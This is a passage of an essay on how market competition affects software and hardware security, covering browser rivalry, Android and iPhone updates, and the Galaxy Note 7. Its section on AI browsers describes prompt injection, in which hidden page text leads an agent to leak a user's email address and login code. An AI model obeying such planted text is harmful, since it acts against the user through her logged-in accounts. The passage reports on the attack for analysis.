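The argument doesn't require every user to see how secure a product is. In the example above, two firms with free products reach the best level of security for society once about 60% of users can see it. De Cornière and Taylor expect the share to be high among businesses, which have IT experts to choose their software, and low among consumers. Free pricing favors the argument, but free products are mostly for consumers, and probably few of them can see security.

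Switching can be harder than it looks, even when the product is free. Jo mentions that changing browsers may mean losing connected services.

A firm will spend less to prevent failures if its rivals share the blame. Kolfal, Patterson and Yeo (2010), in *Market Impact on IT Security Spending*, model two firms that temporarily lose demand after a security incident. In one of their illustrations, a firm makes a profit of 100 per product before security costs and loses 30% of its demand while its own incidents last. If the other firm is unaffected, each spends about 7.5 per product on security. If customers can't tell which firm was at fault, and the two split the same total loss at 15% each, the same equations give spending of about 4.3.

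The last condition, a safer rival, requires more than a second firm in the market. In Jo's model, all firms are equally good at security. If one of two firms had to spend 16 times as much as the other to reach any given level of security, the better firm would provide a level of 0.40 instead of 0.50, and the worse one only 0.10. The better firm can provide less because few users would leave for such a rival.

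A small rival may be safer because attackers ignore it. Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite a model in which writing malware for the Mac isn't worthwhile until the Mac has about a sixth of the market, even if it is no more secure than Windows. Users who move to the Mac for safety bring it closer to that share.

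## Browsers: a race, a monopoly and a second race

The browser market comes closer than most to an experiment on competition and safety, because it had two periods of strong rivalry with a near-monopoly in between. If rivalry draws effort away from safety, browsers should have been less secure during the two races, and Microsoft should have had time to repair its own browser in the years between them. If rivalry raises safety, Microsoft should have neglected security after beating Netscape and returned to it when Firefox appeared.

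### The first race, 1995 to 2001

Netscape posted a test version of its Navigator browser in October 1994, a few days after Ben Slivka put together a small team at Microsoft to build what became Internet Explorer. In *Internet Explorer Has Officially Retired*, Slivka (2021) recalls that the team shipped three versions in 22 months, and that he and many others worked 80 to 100 hours a week for 17 of those months. Netscape was short of testers. In mid-1998 its browser division had 110 software engineers and 50 testers, and it allowed two or three weeks for the final round of debugging. Despite the pace at Microsoft, Slivka's early teams reviewed code every time a programmer submitted some, which was more than Netscape required.

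The first famous browser security flaw was in Netscape's Navigator, and it appeared too early for competition from Microsoft to have caused it. To encrypt a credit card number, a browser needs a key that nobody can guess. *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, by two graduate students, Goldberg and Wagner, showed that Navigator 1.1 derived its keys from the time of day and two numbers that the computer assigns to running programs. On a shared Unix machine, another user could look up the two numbers and estimate the time to the second. That left a million possibilities, which a workstation could test in about 25 seconds.

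Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security, an encryption company, said he had offered to review Netscape's security before the first release and that Netscape had declined. This fits the crowding-out argument, but Goldberg and Wagner blame secrecy and the lack of outside review, not haste. Once the flaw was public, Netscape acted quickly. Its *Security Update news release* (1995) announced test versions of a fix, which outside experts were reviewing. Two weeks later, another press release, *Bugs Bounty* (1995), offered rewards to users who found bugs in the test versions of Navigator 2.0.

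JavaScript, the language for small programs that web pages run in the visitor's browser, is the best-documented case of haste. *JavaScript* (Wirfs-Brock and Eich, 2020) explains that Netscape ruled out several existing languages for business reasons or because they would have taken too long. The company had turned down a low offer from Microsoft and expected Microsoft to attack. Eich wrote the prototype in ten days in May 1995. Netscape froze the features that August to keep Navigator 2.0 on schedule, so the first version contained whatever was working, or nearly working, by then. Shortly before the release, Eich warned of "numerous annoying little bugs".

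JavaScript later became one of the main routes for attacks on the web. In February 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks security threats, warned that attackers could get a trusted website to pass malicious scripts on to its visitors. This problem comes from letting pages carry code at all, so a language designed over two years would probably have had it too, although more time would have removed some of Eich's bugs.

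Microsoft introduced ActiveX, its own way of putting programs into web pages, with Internet Explorer 3 in August 1996. Hopwood (1997) argued in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* that it would be insecure even if Microsoft fixed every bug. An ActiveX program, called a control, either ran with all of the user's permissions or did not run. The main safeguard was a digital signature identifying the control's author, but an honest author could still write a dangerous control. Hopwood found one in Microsoft's online gallery that an attacker could have used to run his own program on a visitor's computer. Weber-Wulff (1997) reported in *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* that in January 1997 hackers from Germany's Chaos Computer Club showed on television a control that slipped a payment order into the financial program Quicken.

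Netscape was racing just as hard, yet it adopted a safer design. Java programs in Navigator ran in a sandbox, which kept them away from the user's files unless the user granted them more access. Hopwood thought Java was insecure too, but less seriously so than ActiveX. Time pressure therefore can't fully explain ActiveX. Reusing components that Microsoft already had was presumably quick, but it also suited developers who knew how to write for Windows. Anderson says security was weak elsewhere in Windows because Microsoft was courting developers.

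Microsoft's decision to tie Internet Explorer more tightly to Windows was one of the decisions that did most harm to security, and it also slowed the company down. According to Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson's findings of fact in the US antitrust case against Microsoft, published by the Department of Justice (2006), senior executive James Allchin argued for the change in late 1996. He said Microsoft could not beat Netscape, which had 80% of the market, by copying it. His colleague Paul Maritz agreed. Microsoft then delayed Windows 98 until Internet Explorer 4 was ready, even though computer makers wanted the new system in time for the holiday season.

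Jackson found that mixing browser code with operating system code made it easier for viruses that got in through the browser to infect the rest of the computer. People who preferred Navigator were also exposed, because Windows 98 sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when they had chosen another browser. Competition caused this harm through Microsoft's effort to shut out a rival, a mechanism that none of the five premises covers. The findings do support the third premise. Jackson wrote that consumers choose software by what it does, because they generally know too little to judge its design.

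### Internet Explorer without a rival, 2001 to 2004

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001 and version 7 in October 2006. In *Dean Hachamovitch*, an interview with the manager of the Internet Explorer team, Lindberg puts the browser's share at about 96% in 2002 and says that Microsoft disbanded the team shortly after version 6.

Hachamovitch's own account is milder. In Microsoft's *What have you guys been doing since IE6*, he writes that many of the team moved to other projects, including parts of the next Windows, MSN, Office and the Xbox, while many others worked on security. They produced updates for three versions of the browser in many languages. He says this wasn't enough.

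Microsoft had mostly stopped developing the browser but continued to patch it. Patches repaired individual flaws, but Internet Explorer's worst weaknesses were in its design, such as giving controls full powers and building the browser into the operating system. Changing those required a major release, and Microsoft did not issue one for three years.

The consequences became hard to ignore in June 2004. On 11 June the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, warned in *Cross-Domain Redirect Vulnerability in Internet Explorer* (2004) that attackers were already using a flaw that let a web page run programs on a visitor's computer. Later that month the Download.Ject attack infected the computers of people who had merely visited compromised websites. In early July Microsoft switched off one of the Windows components involved, and it released the full patch on 30 July, seven weeks after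 the alert.

Naraine (2004) reported that US-CERT had recommended using a browser other than Internet Explorer. Many businesses could not easily switch. According to eWeek, some stayed with Internet Explorer because so much business depended on websites that used ActiveX. ActiveX, a feature from the first race, had made the browser less safe and had also become a switching cost that kept customers from leaving.

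Redmond Channel Partner's *Interim Fix Released for Critical IE Flaw* (2004) called Download.Ject one of the rare cases in which attackers exploited a major flaw before Microsoft had patched it. Usually a patch already existed, but people had not installed it. So Microsoft was still fixing flaws, but its record got worse as Internet Explorer aged. By June 2006 the security firm Secunia counted 20 unpatched flaws in version 6, more than in any other browser.

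Slivka instead blames the neglect on Steve Ballmer, who took over from Gates as chief executive. He says Ballmer wanted to defend Windows and Office against the internet and told the browser team to concentrate on Windows. Slivka is not a neutral source, since he founded the team and had left the company by 2000, but his explanation makes sense. Microsoft had no rival pushing it to improve its browser, and it also had a reason to hold the browser back, because web applications that ran well on any computer threatened its main business. In May 2003 a Microsoft manager announced that new versions of the browser would come only as part of Windows, so anyone who wanted a better one would have had to wait for the next operating system and probably pay for it.

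### Worms, business customers or Firefox?

It is tempting to say that Firefox made Microsoft care about security. The dates show that much of the work began earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July to September 2001 | The Code Red and Nimda worms spread |
| January 2002 | Gates sends his Trustworthy Computing memo |
| January and August 2003 | The Slammer and Blaster worms spread |
| August 2004 | Microsoft releases Windows XP Service Pack 2 |
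| November 2004 | Mozilla releases Firefox 1.0 |
| February 2005 | Microsoft announces Internet Explorer 7 |
| October 2006 | Microsoft releases Internet Explorer 7 |

The worms got in mostly through other parts of Windows and Microsoft's server software, and they did great damage to businesses. After Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both 2001 worms to look immediately for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Four months later Gates told all his staff in a memo that when they faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". The memo led to the halt in development in early 2002. About 8,500 engineers helped review Windows. Gates later wrote that the work took nearly twice the 30 days planned and cost more than $100 million.

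Service Pack 2 was a free update that turned on a firewall by default, blocked pop-up windows and limited what ActiveX controls and web pages could do. Hachamovitch told Lindberg that it was a response to customers who, in 2003, wanted more security from Internet Explorer. Work on the update took engineers away from the next version of Windows, which was already late. Microsoft had more than 90% of both the browser and consumer operating system markets at the time, so the update is the best evidence in browser history that a dominant firm will invest heavily in safety.

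Microsoft did, however, face competition in web servers, where Apache was free and more widely used, and Gartner was telling Microsoft's customers to consider switching. Desktop and server versions of Windows shared much of the code that the engineers reviewed, so home users may have benefited from competition for business customers. Those business customers also met two of the conditions that consumers often fail to meet, since they employed people who could judge security and they could switch to another product.

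Three months after Firefox 1.0 came out, Microsoft reversed its 2003 plan and decided to release Internet Explorer 7 for existing computers. In the blog post *IE7*, Hachamovitch credited customers, analysts and business partners who wanted more security sooner. He did not mention Firefox, but several readers commented that there would have been no new version without it. Computerworld reported that another Microsoft manager, Tony Chor, said security problems had led the company to redesign the browser.

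The two explanations are compatible, because Microsoft had more reason to act on security complaints once the people complaining could switch to another browser. By the time Lindberg interviewed Hachamovitch, Internet Explorer's share had fallen to about 85%, and version 7 had come out six days before Firefox 2.0. The worms and business customers are enough to explain Service Pack 2, but it is hard to explain without Firefox why Microsoft dropped its plan to make users wait for a new version of Windows.

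### The second race and security as a selling point

An undated lecture slide on Columbia University's website, *Time to Market Wins*, sums up the pessimistic view of software markets: "reliability and security don't build market share". Firefox is the obvious counterexample. It did not run ActiveX controls, and US-CERT had given it excellent publicity five months before version 1.0. But it also had tabs, which let people keep several pages open in one window. Neowin's *A quick look back at Microsoft Internet Explorer 6.0* (2023) attributes Firefox's popularity to both new features and fewer security problems. Nobody knows how many people would have switched for security alone.

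Google promoted Chrome partly on security from its launch in 2008. The most exposed part of a browser is the code that interprets web pages, because it processes whatever a website sends. In Internet Explorer 6 this code ran with all the user's permissions, so a single flaw could give an attacker control of the whole computer. Chrome applied the idea of the Java sandbox to entire pages. It runs the code in separate processes that cannot freely read files or install programs, and a more trusted part of the browser decides whether to grant their requests. An attacker therefore usually needs two flaws, one to take over the page's process and another to escape the sandbox.

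Microsoft had already released a weaker form of this protection in Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista. Mozilla did not begin moving web pages into a separate process for most Firefox users until 2016, partly because the change broke many of the add-ons that people liked Firefox for. So even a browser that had won users with security spent eight years behind a rival on one of the most important defences.

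Chrome also installed updates in the background without prompting users. In 2009, Thomas Duebendorfer of Google Switzerland and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich found that three weeks after a new release, 97% of Chrome's users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Apple's Safari and 24% for Opera. Installing patches this quickly may have helped users as much as writing them faster, and it required no effort from them. Mozilla later adopted silent updates too.

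Bug bounties show firms responding to each other directly. In August 2004 Mozilla offered $500 for each critical security flaw reported, with funding from a Linux company and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth (Mozilla, *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*, 2004). Google started paying for flaws in Chrome in January 2010. That July Mozilla raised its reward to $3,000, and within a week Google raised its top reward to $3,133.70. Microsoft did not pay for browser flaws until 2013. The sums were tiny for Google, so they are better evidence that rivals were attending to security than that they were investing heavily in it.

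Users cannot see how secure a browser is, and public hacking contests are about the closest the market has come to showing them how browsers compare. At Pwn2Own, a contest that began in Vancouver in 2007, contestants who break into a computer win it, along with money. In 2009 a single contestant defeated Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari. Nobody broke into Chrome that year or in the following two, which the press reported widely. In 2016 the organisers left Firefox out because they wanted browsers that had made serious security improvements in the past year.

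The hacking contest is a crude measure of browser security. In 2011 the contestant who had signed up to attack Chrome never appeared, so Chrome's survival that year is weak evidence of how strong its defences were. Contestants broke into it the following year.

Chrome overtook Internet Explorer in 2012, helped by its security but also by its speed and by Google's ability to advertise it on the most visited page on the web. Google earned its money from people using the web, so it had reason to make browsing safer even for those who used other browsers. Microsoft's reasons had been almost the opposite, if Slivka is right. The second race may have gone better for security than the first partly because Google made its money differently from Microsoft.

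### Fast JavaScript

The second race also made browsers less safe in at least one respect. When Google launched Chrome, it promoted the speed of V8, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. V8 contains a just-in-time compiler, which turns a page's JavaScript into machine instructions while the page runs. Mozilla and Apple announced fast compilers of their own within weeks of Chrome's launch, and reviewers began ranking browsers by their scores on speed tests.

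These compilers are hard to make safe. To produce fast code, they assume that a program will keep handling the same kinds of data. If the compiler fails to detect that an assumption no longer holds, a malicious page may be able to read or change memory that it should not reach. Compilers also need to write new instructions into memory and run them, which some of the best defences are designed to prevent.

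Mozilla released its compiler in Firefox 3.5 on 30 June 2009. About two weeks later, someone published code that exploited a flaw in it. Mozilla advised users to switch the compiler off until it could release a patch, which it did on 16 July.

In August 2021 Johnathan Norman, who led vulnerability research for Microsoft's Edge browser, published figures on how many security flaws involved the compilers. About 45% of the vulnerabilities recorded since 2019 in V8, the JavaScript engine that Edge by then shared with Chrome, concerned the compiler. The compiler's share of all browser flaws is lower, since V8 is only one part of the browser. Norman also cited a Mozilla analysis in which more than half of the Chrome exploits that attackers had used depended on a compiler bug.

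Norman's team tried switching the compiler off, in an experiment it called Super Duper Secure Mode. Attackers could then no longer exploit the compiler's bugs, and Edge could turn on defences that the compiler had ruled out. Scores on one JavaScript speed test fell by as much as 58%, but the team found no change in most of its tests of ordinary use, and Norman wrote that people rarely noticed a difference in daily browsing. Microsoft later made the experiment an optional setting. Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022 for people who might be targets of spyware, also switches off Safari's compiler.

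If Norman is right about daily browsing, browser makers accepted a large security risk for speed that many users would barely miss. This is the kind of crowding out that the second premise describes, and it happened at the same firms that were building sandboxes and raising bounties. A browser maker that switched its compiler off by default would drop to the bottom of every speed comparison, and few users would learn that its browser had become safer. But games, maps and online document editors need fast JavaScript, and without it some of them would have remained installed programs with fuller access to the computer.

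### Apple's browser-engine rule

Google and Mozilla also make browsers for the iPhone, but for most of the phone's history Apple has required all iPhone browsers to use WebKit, the engine that interprets pages and runs their code in Safari. Under this rule, Chrome on an iPhone combines Google's menus and services with Apple's engine, so someone who switches from Safari to Chrome to avoid a flaw in WebKit is still exposed to it.

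The campaign group Open Web Advocacy compares this with other systems, where people can use a different browser until a patch arrives, or switch permanently if their browser has a bad record. It adds that iPhone users have to wait for an update to the whole operating system, as Internet Explorer's users once did. The second complaint has weakened since 2023, when Apple began releasing some urgent fixes separately from its normal updates.

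Apple defends the rule on security grounds. With one engine, a single update from Apple protects every browser on the phone, even if other browser makers are slow to respond. Apple also avoids giving outside companies the special access to memory that a fast JavaScript compiler needs. These are real advantages, but they depend on Apple being good at security, and the rule removes some of the pressure on Apple because rivals can't win iPhone users with a safer engine. Rivals can still compete on other features, such as privacy settings and warnings about fraudulent sites.

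Governments have begun to overturn the rule. In the European Union, Apple has allowed other engines since March 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, a law on dominant platforms. Japan's smartphone law has had the same effect since December 2025. Apple kept the rule elsewhere when it made these changes. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that the rule harmed competition. In October 2025 it gave Apple a special status that lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct.

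Allowing other browser engines on the iPhone in Europe has not been enough to create competition. More than a year after the change, no major browser maker had released its own engine there. Apple required a separate app for Europe, so a company like Google would have had to maintain two iPhone browsers and persuade its existing users to switch.

### Browsers with AI agents

Since 2025 several companies have released browsers with built-in AI agents, which can read pages, fill in forms, send messages and buy things on the user's behalf. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. The language model behind the agent receives the user's request and the text of web pages together, and it can treat text on a page as an instruction. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a page, and the agent may carry them out using accounts the user is logged in to, such as her email or bank. ActiveX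 had a similar problem in the 1990s, when content from a website could run with the full permissions of the person visiting it.

The AI search company Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in July 2025. The next month Brave, a rival browser maker that was developing its own agent, published a demonstration in which hidden text on a web page led Comet to give away a user's email address and a login code. Brave also reported that Perplexity's first fixes were incomplete. Brave had an interest in embarrassing a competitor, but its report gave the public safety information that Perplexity had not provided.

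OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. A day later Dane Stuckey, the company's head of information security, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". In December OpenAI wrote that the problem, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. By its own account, the company released Atlas before solving the problem, but it did build in some limits. The agent could not install extensions, it paused on certain sensitive sites such as banks, and users could run it without giving it access to their accounts.

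Anthropic was more cautious about whom it exposed. In August 2025 it gave its Chrome extension to 1,000 paying subscribers and published its test results. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, on a different test, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Within weeks it opened the extension to all its paying customers. Google announced an agent for Chrome in September 2025 and described its defences before releasing it widely. The defences included a second model to check each planned action, limits on the websites the agent could use, and bounties of up to $20,000.

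None of the four companies waited for a solution before releasing an agent. That doesn't prove crowding out, because a company without rivals might not have waited either. If OpenAI is right that no complete solution will come, waiting for one would mean never releasing an agent. Competition more likely affected how many people received the agents early and how much the agents could do. Anthropic and OpenAI faced many of the same rivals but made different choices about how many people got early access, so the companies evidently had some freedom.

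The fourth premise, that faults can be fixed later, is much weaker for AI browsers than it was for earlier ones. Netscape could repair its key generator with one update. Developers can make prompt injection rarer by training models and restricting agents, but attackers can keep trying new wording. An agent that resists 99% of attempts will still fail many times if it meets enough of them. In December 2025 Gartner, which in 2001 had told companies to consider alternatives to Microsoft's web server, advised them to block AI browsers for now.

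## Phones: who pays for security updates

Apple's iPhone has competed with phones running Google's Android since 2008. For most of that time, iPhone owners could usually install a security fix on the day Apple announced it, while many Android owners waited months and some never got one. This difference comes mostly from who does the work of an update and who pays for it. Rivalry between Apple and Google can't explain it on its own, because both firms faced that rivalry.

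### One company or several

Apple designs the phone, its main processor and its operating system, and it sends updates to customers without waiting for carriers to approve them. Under its browser-engine rule, the same update usually also fixes every browser on the phone. Apple pays for the fix, but it also keeps the benefit if safer phones attract or retain customers.

An Android security fix passes through several firms. It may begin in Linux, the open-source system on which Google builds Android. Google publishes fixes in a monthly bulletin. Chip makers write their own code for the phone's processors, and four of them supply 99% of the market, according to *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024). The phone maker combines and tests the code, and a carrier then approves the update for phones sold under its brand. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and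 colleagues, 2024) estimates that Samsung has to prepare about 20,000 variants of each update to cover all its models, countries and carriers.

Most of these firms gain little from security updates. The chip maker and the phone maker earned their money when they sold the hardware, and a well-maintained old phone may delay the next sale. A carrier that approves an update has to deal with the complaints if something breaks. Each firm's work is also wasted if the next one does nothing, and a customer whose phone is hacked can't tell which of them was late. In Kolfal and colleagues' model, firms spend less on security when customers can't tell who is to blame.

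Klischies and colleagues cite earlier research in which Microsoft and Apple had an update ready on the day of publication for 76% to 78% of the vulnerabilities in their operating systems. That comparison slightly favors Microsoft and Apple, because a firm that writes its own patches can often delay announcing a vulnerability until the patch is ready.

### The Cambridge study

*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) has the best early measurements of Android security. Its data came from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed an app that recorded each device's Android version. The researchers checked these versions against 11 critical vulnerabilities that affected Android phones of every make.

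A device counted as insecure if its version had a known flaw and it had received no update that might have fixed it, and as "maybe secure" if it had received such an update. Leaving out the "maybe secure" devices, an average of 87.7% were insecure between July 2011 and July 2015. Devices received only 1.26 updates a year. An insecure device had not necessarily been attacked, since an attacker still had to get a malicious app or other code onto it.

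The researchers also gave each manufacturer a score out of ten:

FUM = 4*f* + 3*u* + 3 × 2/(1 + *e*ᵐ)

Here *f* is the share of devices free of critical vulnerabilities, *u* is the share running the newest version the manufacturer has shipped on any of its devices, and *m* is the average number of known vulnerabilities it has not fixed on any device. A manufacturer with *f* = 1, *u* = 1 and *m* = 0 would score 10. For Android as a whole, *f* was 0.123, *u* was 0.052 and *m* was 0.53, for a score of 0.49 + 0.16 + 2.22 = 2.87. Most of those points come from the last term, which rises once a manufacturer fixes a vulnerability on any phone, even if few customers receive the fix.

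LG scored 3.97, Samsung 2.75 and the Bangladeshi brand Walton 0.27. Google's Nexus phones scored 5.17. The Nexus phones are especially informative because other companies built them but Google sent the updates. Samsung made the Galaxy Nexus, which scored 4.71, one of the highest scores for any phone in the study. It also made the Galaxy S III, which it updated itself, and one version of that phone had one of the lowest scores, 0.58.

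Thomas and colleagues concluded that phone makers were the main bottleneck in Android updates. Once a new version appeared on a phone model, half of that model's devices had it within 30 days, so owners and carriers can't have delayed updates for long. Across all Android devices, a new version took 350 days to reach half. They did not measure iPhones, and in slides on the study they listed the idea that Apple's approach is more secure only as a hypothesis.

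"Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem" (2015) compared Android to a market for lemons, because a manufacturer knows whether it will keep updating a phone and the buyer doesn't. The paper scored manufacturers on security to try to give buyers some of that information.

### After Stagefright

In July 2015 Joshua Drake of the security firm Zimperium announced a set of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles video and sound. An attacker who knew someone's phone number could take over the phone by sending a message, in some cases before the owner had opened the message. Zimperium estimated that 950 million devices were at risk. Google had accepted Drake's patches within two days of receiving them that spring, but the patches could not protect anyone until phone makers sent them out.

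Within two weeks of the Stagefright announcement, Google and Samsung both said they would release security updates every month. Apple's better record presumably made the flaw more embarrassing for them. But publicity also made slow patching visible to phone buyers, which rivalry had failed to do in the previous seven years.

Google then changed Android so that updates depended less on other firms. Before Android 8, released in 2017, each new version had to be adapted to the chipset in every phone model. Android 8 began to standardise the connection between Google's system and the chip makers' code, so a phone maker could install a new version without waiting for the chip maker. With Android 10, in 2019, Google began sending fixes for some parts of the system directly to phones through its Play service, bypassing makers and carriers. By the time of Acar and colleagues' study, this covered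 25 components. Google paid for engineering that made it cheaper for its partners to keep phones secure. A platform owner has reason to do this if its partners' neglect drives users to a rival.

Updates have become faster since then. Acar and colleagues collected 367,000 official update records for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google, covering 2014 to 2023. Samsung's phones received an update every 50 days on average while Samsung supported them, or about seven a year. Xiaomi's average delay fell from 163 days for the patches of December 2018 to 25 days in 2023. Google sent its Pixel phones every monthly update without delay. (One of the study's authors works at Google.)

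The measured delay in delivering a fix depends on the starting date. Acar and colleagues count from Google's bulletin, which favors Google because it can publish the bulletin and update its own phones at the same time. Klischies and colleagues count from when a chip maker announces the flaw. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, count from when the fix enters Linux, where anyone can read it.

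| Study | Phones | Delay until the maker's update |
|---|---|---|
| Acar and colleagues | On monthly updates | 24 days |
| Acar and colleagues | On quarterly or half-yearly updates | 41 or 63 days |
| Klischies and colleagues | With chipset flaws | 71 days (median) |
| Shehada and Qian | Pixel 9 and 10 | 181 days (median) |

The last figure rests on only eight cases, but it suggests even Google, which runs Android, can take half a year to pass on a public fix. The chipset figure leaves out flaws that never appeared in any list of fixes, about 41% of those Klischies and colleagues checked. Some makers may have fixed these without saying so, but owners can't tell.

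Carriers can still delay updates. Acar and colleagues found four versions of Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold3, made for different American carriers, that had gone almost ten months without an update, although Samsung listed the phone for monthly ones. By then 142 known vulnerabilities affected them. In November 2026, Pixel owners on T-Mobile's network were left on October's software. *Pixel's November update is still missing* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that customers of Mint Mobile and Tello, which use the same network, were also waiting, which suggested that T-Mobile was the cause. *T-Mobile Pixel users are getting their November and December updates at once* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that the updates arrived after about a month and that nobody had explained the delay.

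### From two years to seven

Acar and colleagues found that Samsung's phones had received updates for an average of 757 days, or just over two years. This understates the full support period because some of the phones were still receiving updates. Promised update periods for new phones have since become much longer.

| Date | Promise or law |
|---|---|
| May 2011 | Google, phone makers and carriers promise updates for 18 months after launch, if the hardware allows |
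| August 2015 | Google promises at least three years of security patches for Nexus phones |
| February 2021 | Samsung promises four years |
| October 2021 | Google promises five years for the Pixel 6 |
| February 2022 | Samsung promises five years for its new flagships |
| June 2023 | The EU adopts a rule on updates |
| October 2023 | Google promises seven years for the Pixel 8 |
| January 2024 | Samsung promises seven years for the Galaxy S24 |
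| April 2024 | The UK requires makers to state the support period |
| June 2025 | The EU rule takes effect |

From 2021, Google and Samsung seem to have competed to promise longer support. Shops can print a support period next to the price, so firms can compete on it more easily than on the quality of their code. The promise also costs little at first, because the phone maker gets the sale immediately and bears most of the cost years later.

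The law may nevertheless have influenced Google's choice of seven years. The European Commission (2025) says the EU rule keeps updates available for at least five years after the last unit of a model is sold. A phone sold for two years would therefore need seven years of updates from its launch. Google made its promise less than four months after the EU adopted the rule, and the German government had called for seven years of updates in 2021.

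I would expect a firm that cared only about the law, though, to wait until June 2025 and to promise less outside Europe. Google and Samsung promised seven years of updates before then, and did so worldwide. Rivalry probably explains most of the timing of these promises for expensive phones, while the law and the debate before it gave both firms a target.

Cheap phones are a better test of the law, because their makers compete mainly on price. heise online's *5 years of updates* surveyed manufacturers about six months after the EU rule took effect. Honor and Xiaomi offered six years of security patches on several mid-range models, as did Samsung on the cheap Galaxy A17 5G. Motorola offered two or three years on three of its cheapest phones, with no new versions of Android. Its lawyers saw no conflict with the rule, whose English text requires makers to provide updates free of charge for five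 years "if they provide" them at all.

Android Authority reports that the Finnish authorities agree that makers only have to keep existing updates available, not produce new ones. Malte Kramme, a law professor in Hannover, told heise online that the wording was poor, but he doubted that legislators meant to pass a rule that regulates nothing. The European Commission's *Do Android update requirements cover only minor versions* repeats the "if" and adds that the aim is to make sure users keep receiving updates. The Commission's reading is not binding, so a court may have to decide. The rule also gives makers four months to deliver a security update after its release, according to iFixit's *Ecodesign for Smartphones Now in Effect*, which is longer than most of the delays in the studies above.

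In the UK, by contrast, the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) require makers to publish a support period but let them choose its length. The regulations define this period as a minimum length of time with an end date. This addresses the lemons problem because buyers can now look up the date, though it is unclear whether many do. On 30 November 2026, KBY Technologies' *Phone Security Updates* (2026) found Motorola's UK website selling the moto e15 for £69.98 with security updates due to end the following month. Flagships from Samsung, Google and Motorola had updates until 2033.

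The cost per phone helps explain the gap. If maintaining a model costs $10 million a year, however many people own it, seven years of support cost $3.50 per phone for a model with 20 million owners and $140 per phone for one with 500,000. Makers share much of the work between models, so the real difference in cost must be smaller, but a brand with many cheap models that sell poorly still has good reason to end support early.

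A long update promise can still be weak. Motorola's new flagship, the Signature 27, gets "up to" seven years of updates, with patches every two months instead of every month, and the company doesn't guarantee even that schedule (Keverenge, 2026, *Motorola Signature 27's seven-year update promise comes with a pretty big asterisk*). Grush (2026), in *The Signature 27 is Motorola's last chance to get Android updates right*, is sceptical because Motorola has broken such promises before. Apple, by contrast, promised only five years in its UK statement for the iPhone 15 Pro Max, less than Google or Samsung, but in January 2023 it patched the iPhone 5s, which was more than nine years old.

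### Encryption that slowed phones down

The second premise of the crowding-out argument is that firms must give up speed or features to improve safety. Phone encryption is a clean test of this premise because Apple and Google announced the same protection within a day of each other.

In September 2014 Apple released iOS 8, which by default encrypted most personal data with a key that depended on the owner's passcode. Apple said it could no longer unlock phones running it for the police. The next day Google said the upcoming version of Android would also encrypt phones by default. Android had offered encryption as an option since 2011, but few people had turned it on.

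Google's Nexus 6 went on sale that autumn with encryption on. The technology site AnandTech compared it with an unencrypted Nexus 6 and found that it was about 81% slower at reading large files and about 63% slower at reading small pieces of data. By early 2015 Google had relaxed its rules so that other makers' new phones didn't have to encrypt by default, citing performance problems on some of its partners' phones.

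Google backed down because encryption slowed Android phones. The size of the slowdown depended on the hardware. Apple had built dedicated encryption hardware into every iPhone since 2009, so iOS 8 did not make iPhones noticeably slower. Google had to work with whatever chips its partners chose, and many of those partners competed on price and benchmark scores.

The retreat was also temporary. Android 6, released in October 2015, required encryption on new phones with fast enough processors. In 2019, Google developed a method that worked on cheap processors and made encryption compulsory for all new phones that came with Android 10. Competition with Apple probably led Google to make its promise sooner, but competition between Android makers then helped to delay its fulfilment by about a year for good phones and five years for the cheapest.

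### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung announced the Galaxy Note 7 on 2 August 2016 and began selling it on 19 August, four weeks before the iPhone 7 went on sale. Within days, some phones caught fire. On 2 September Samsung stopped sales and offered to replace all 2.5 million phones it had shipped. Some of the replacements caught fire too, one on a passenger plane before take-off, and in October Samsung discontinued the model.

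That September, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Samsung's managers had heard the next iPhone would look much like the last one and saw a chance to win customers. They launched the Note 7 about ten days earlier in the year than its predecessor and pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. Samsung replied that it releases products only when they are ready. The reported rush fits the first premise almost exactly, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

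Samsung published the results of its investigation in January 2017. Its engineers had tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, and three outside firms had investigated separately. The phones used batteries from two suppliers, and each supplier's batteries had a different fault. The first supplier's casing left too little room for the electrodes and bent them in one corner. The second supplier's batteries had badly finished welds that could pierce the layer separating the electrodes, and some of the batteries lacked insulating tape. Samsung had relied on the second supplier for the replacement phones after wrongly deciding that only the first supplier's batteries had a problem. None of the investigators concluded that the launch date had caused the fires.

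Ten more days of ordinary testing would probably have found nothing. By mid-September, Samsung had received 92 reports of batteries overheating in the US, out of about a million phones there. At that rate, a company that used 1,000 phones normally for a month would have had only a 9% chance of seeing one overheat. X-raying batteries and taking them apart would have been more likely to reveal the problem, and Samsung added both checks afterwards. If competition did harm here, it was probably more by encouraging an ambitious battery design and hurrying suppliers than by cutting the last few days of tests.

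Samsung put the cost of the Note 7's battery fault at about $5.3 billion. Its mobile division's operating profit fell by 96% in the third quarter of 2016 compared with a year earlier, and Apple outsold it in the fourth quarter. The third and fourth premises did not hold for the Note 7, because a download can't repair a faulty battery and anyone can see a fire. Samsung also paid for most of the harm. Yet none of this deterred Samsung in advance. For a firm that saw a 1% chance of losing $5.3 billion, the expected loss would be $53 million, and a ten-day lead over Apple might well have seemed worth more.

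### What attackers pay

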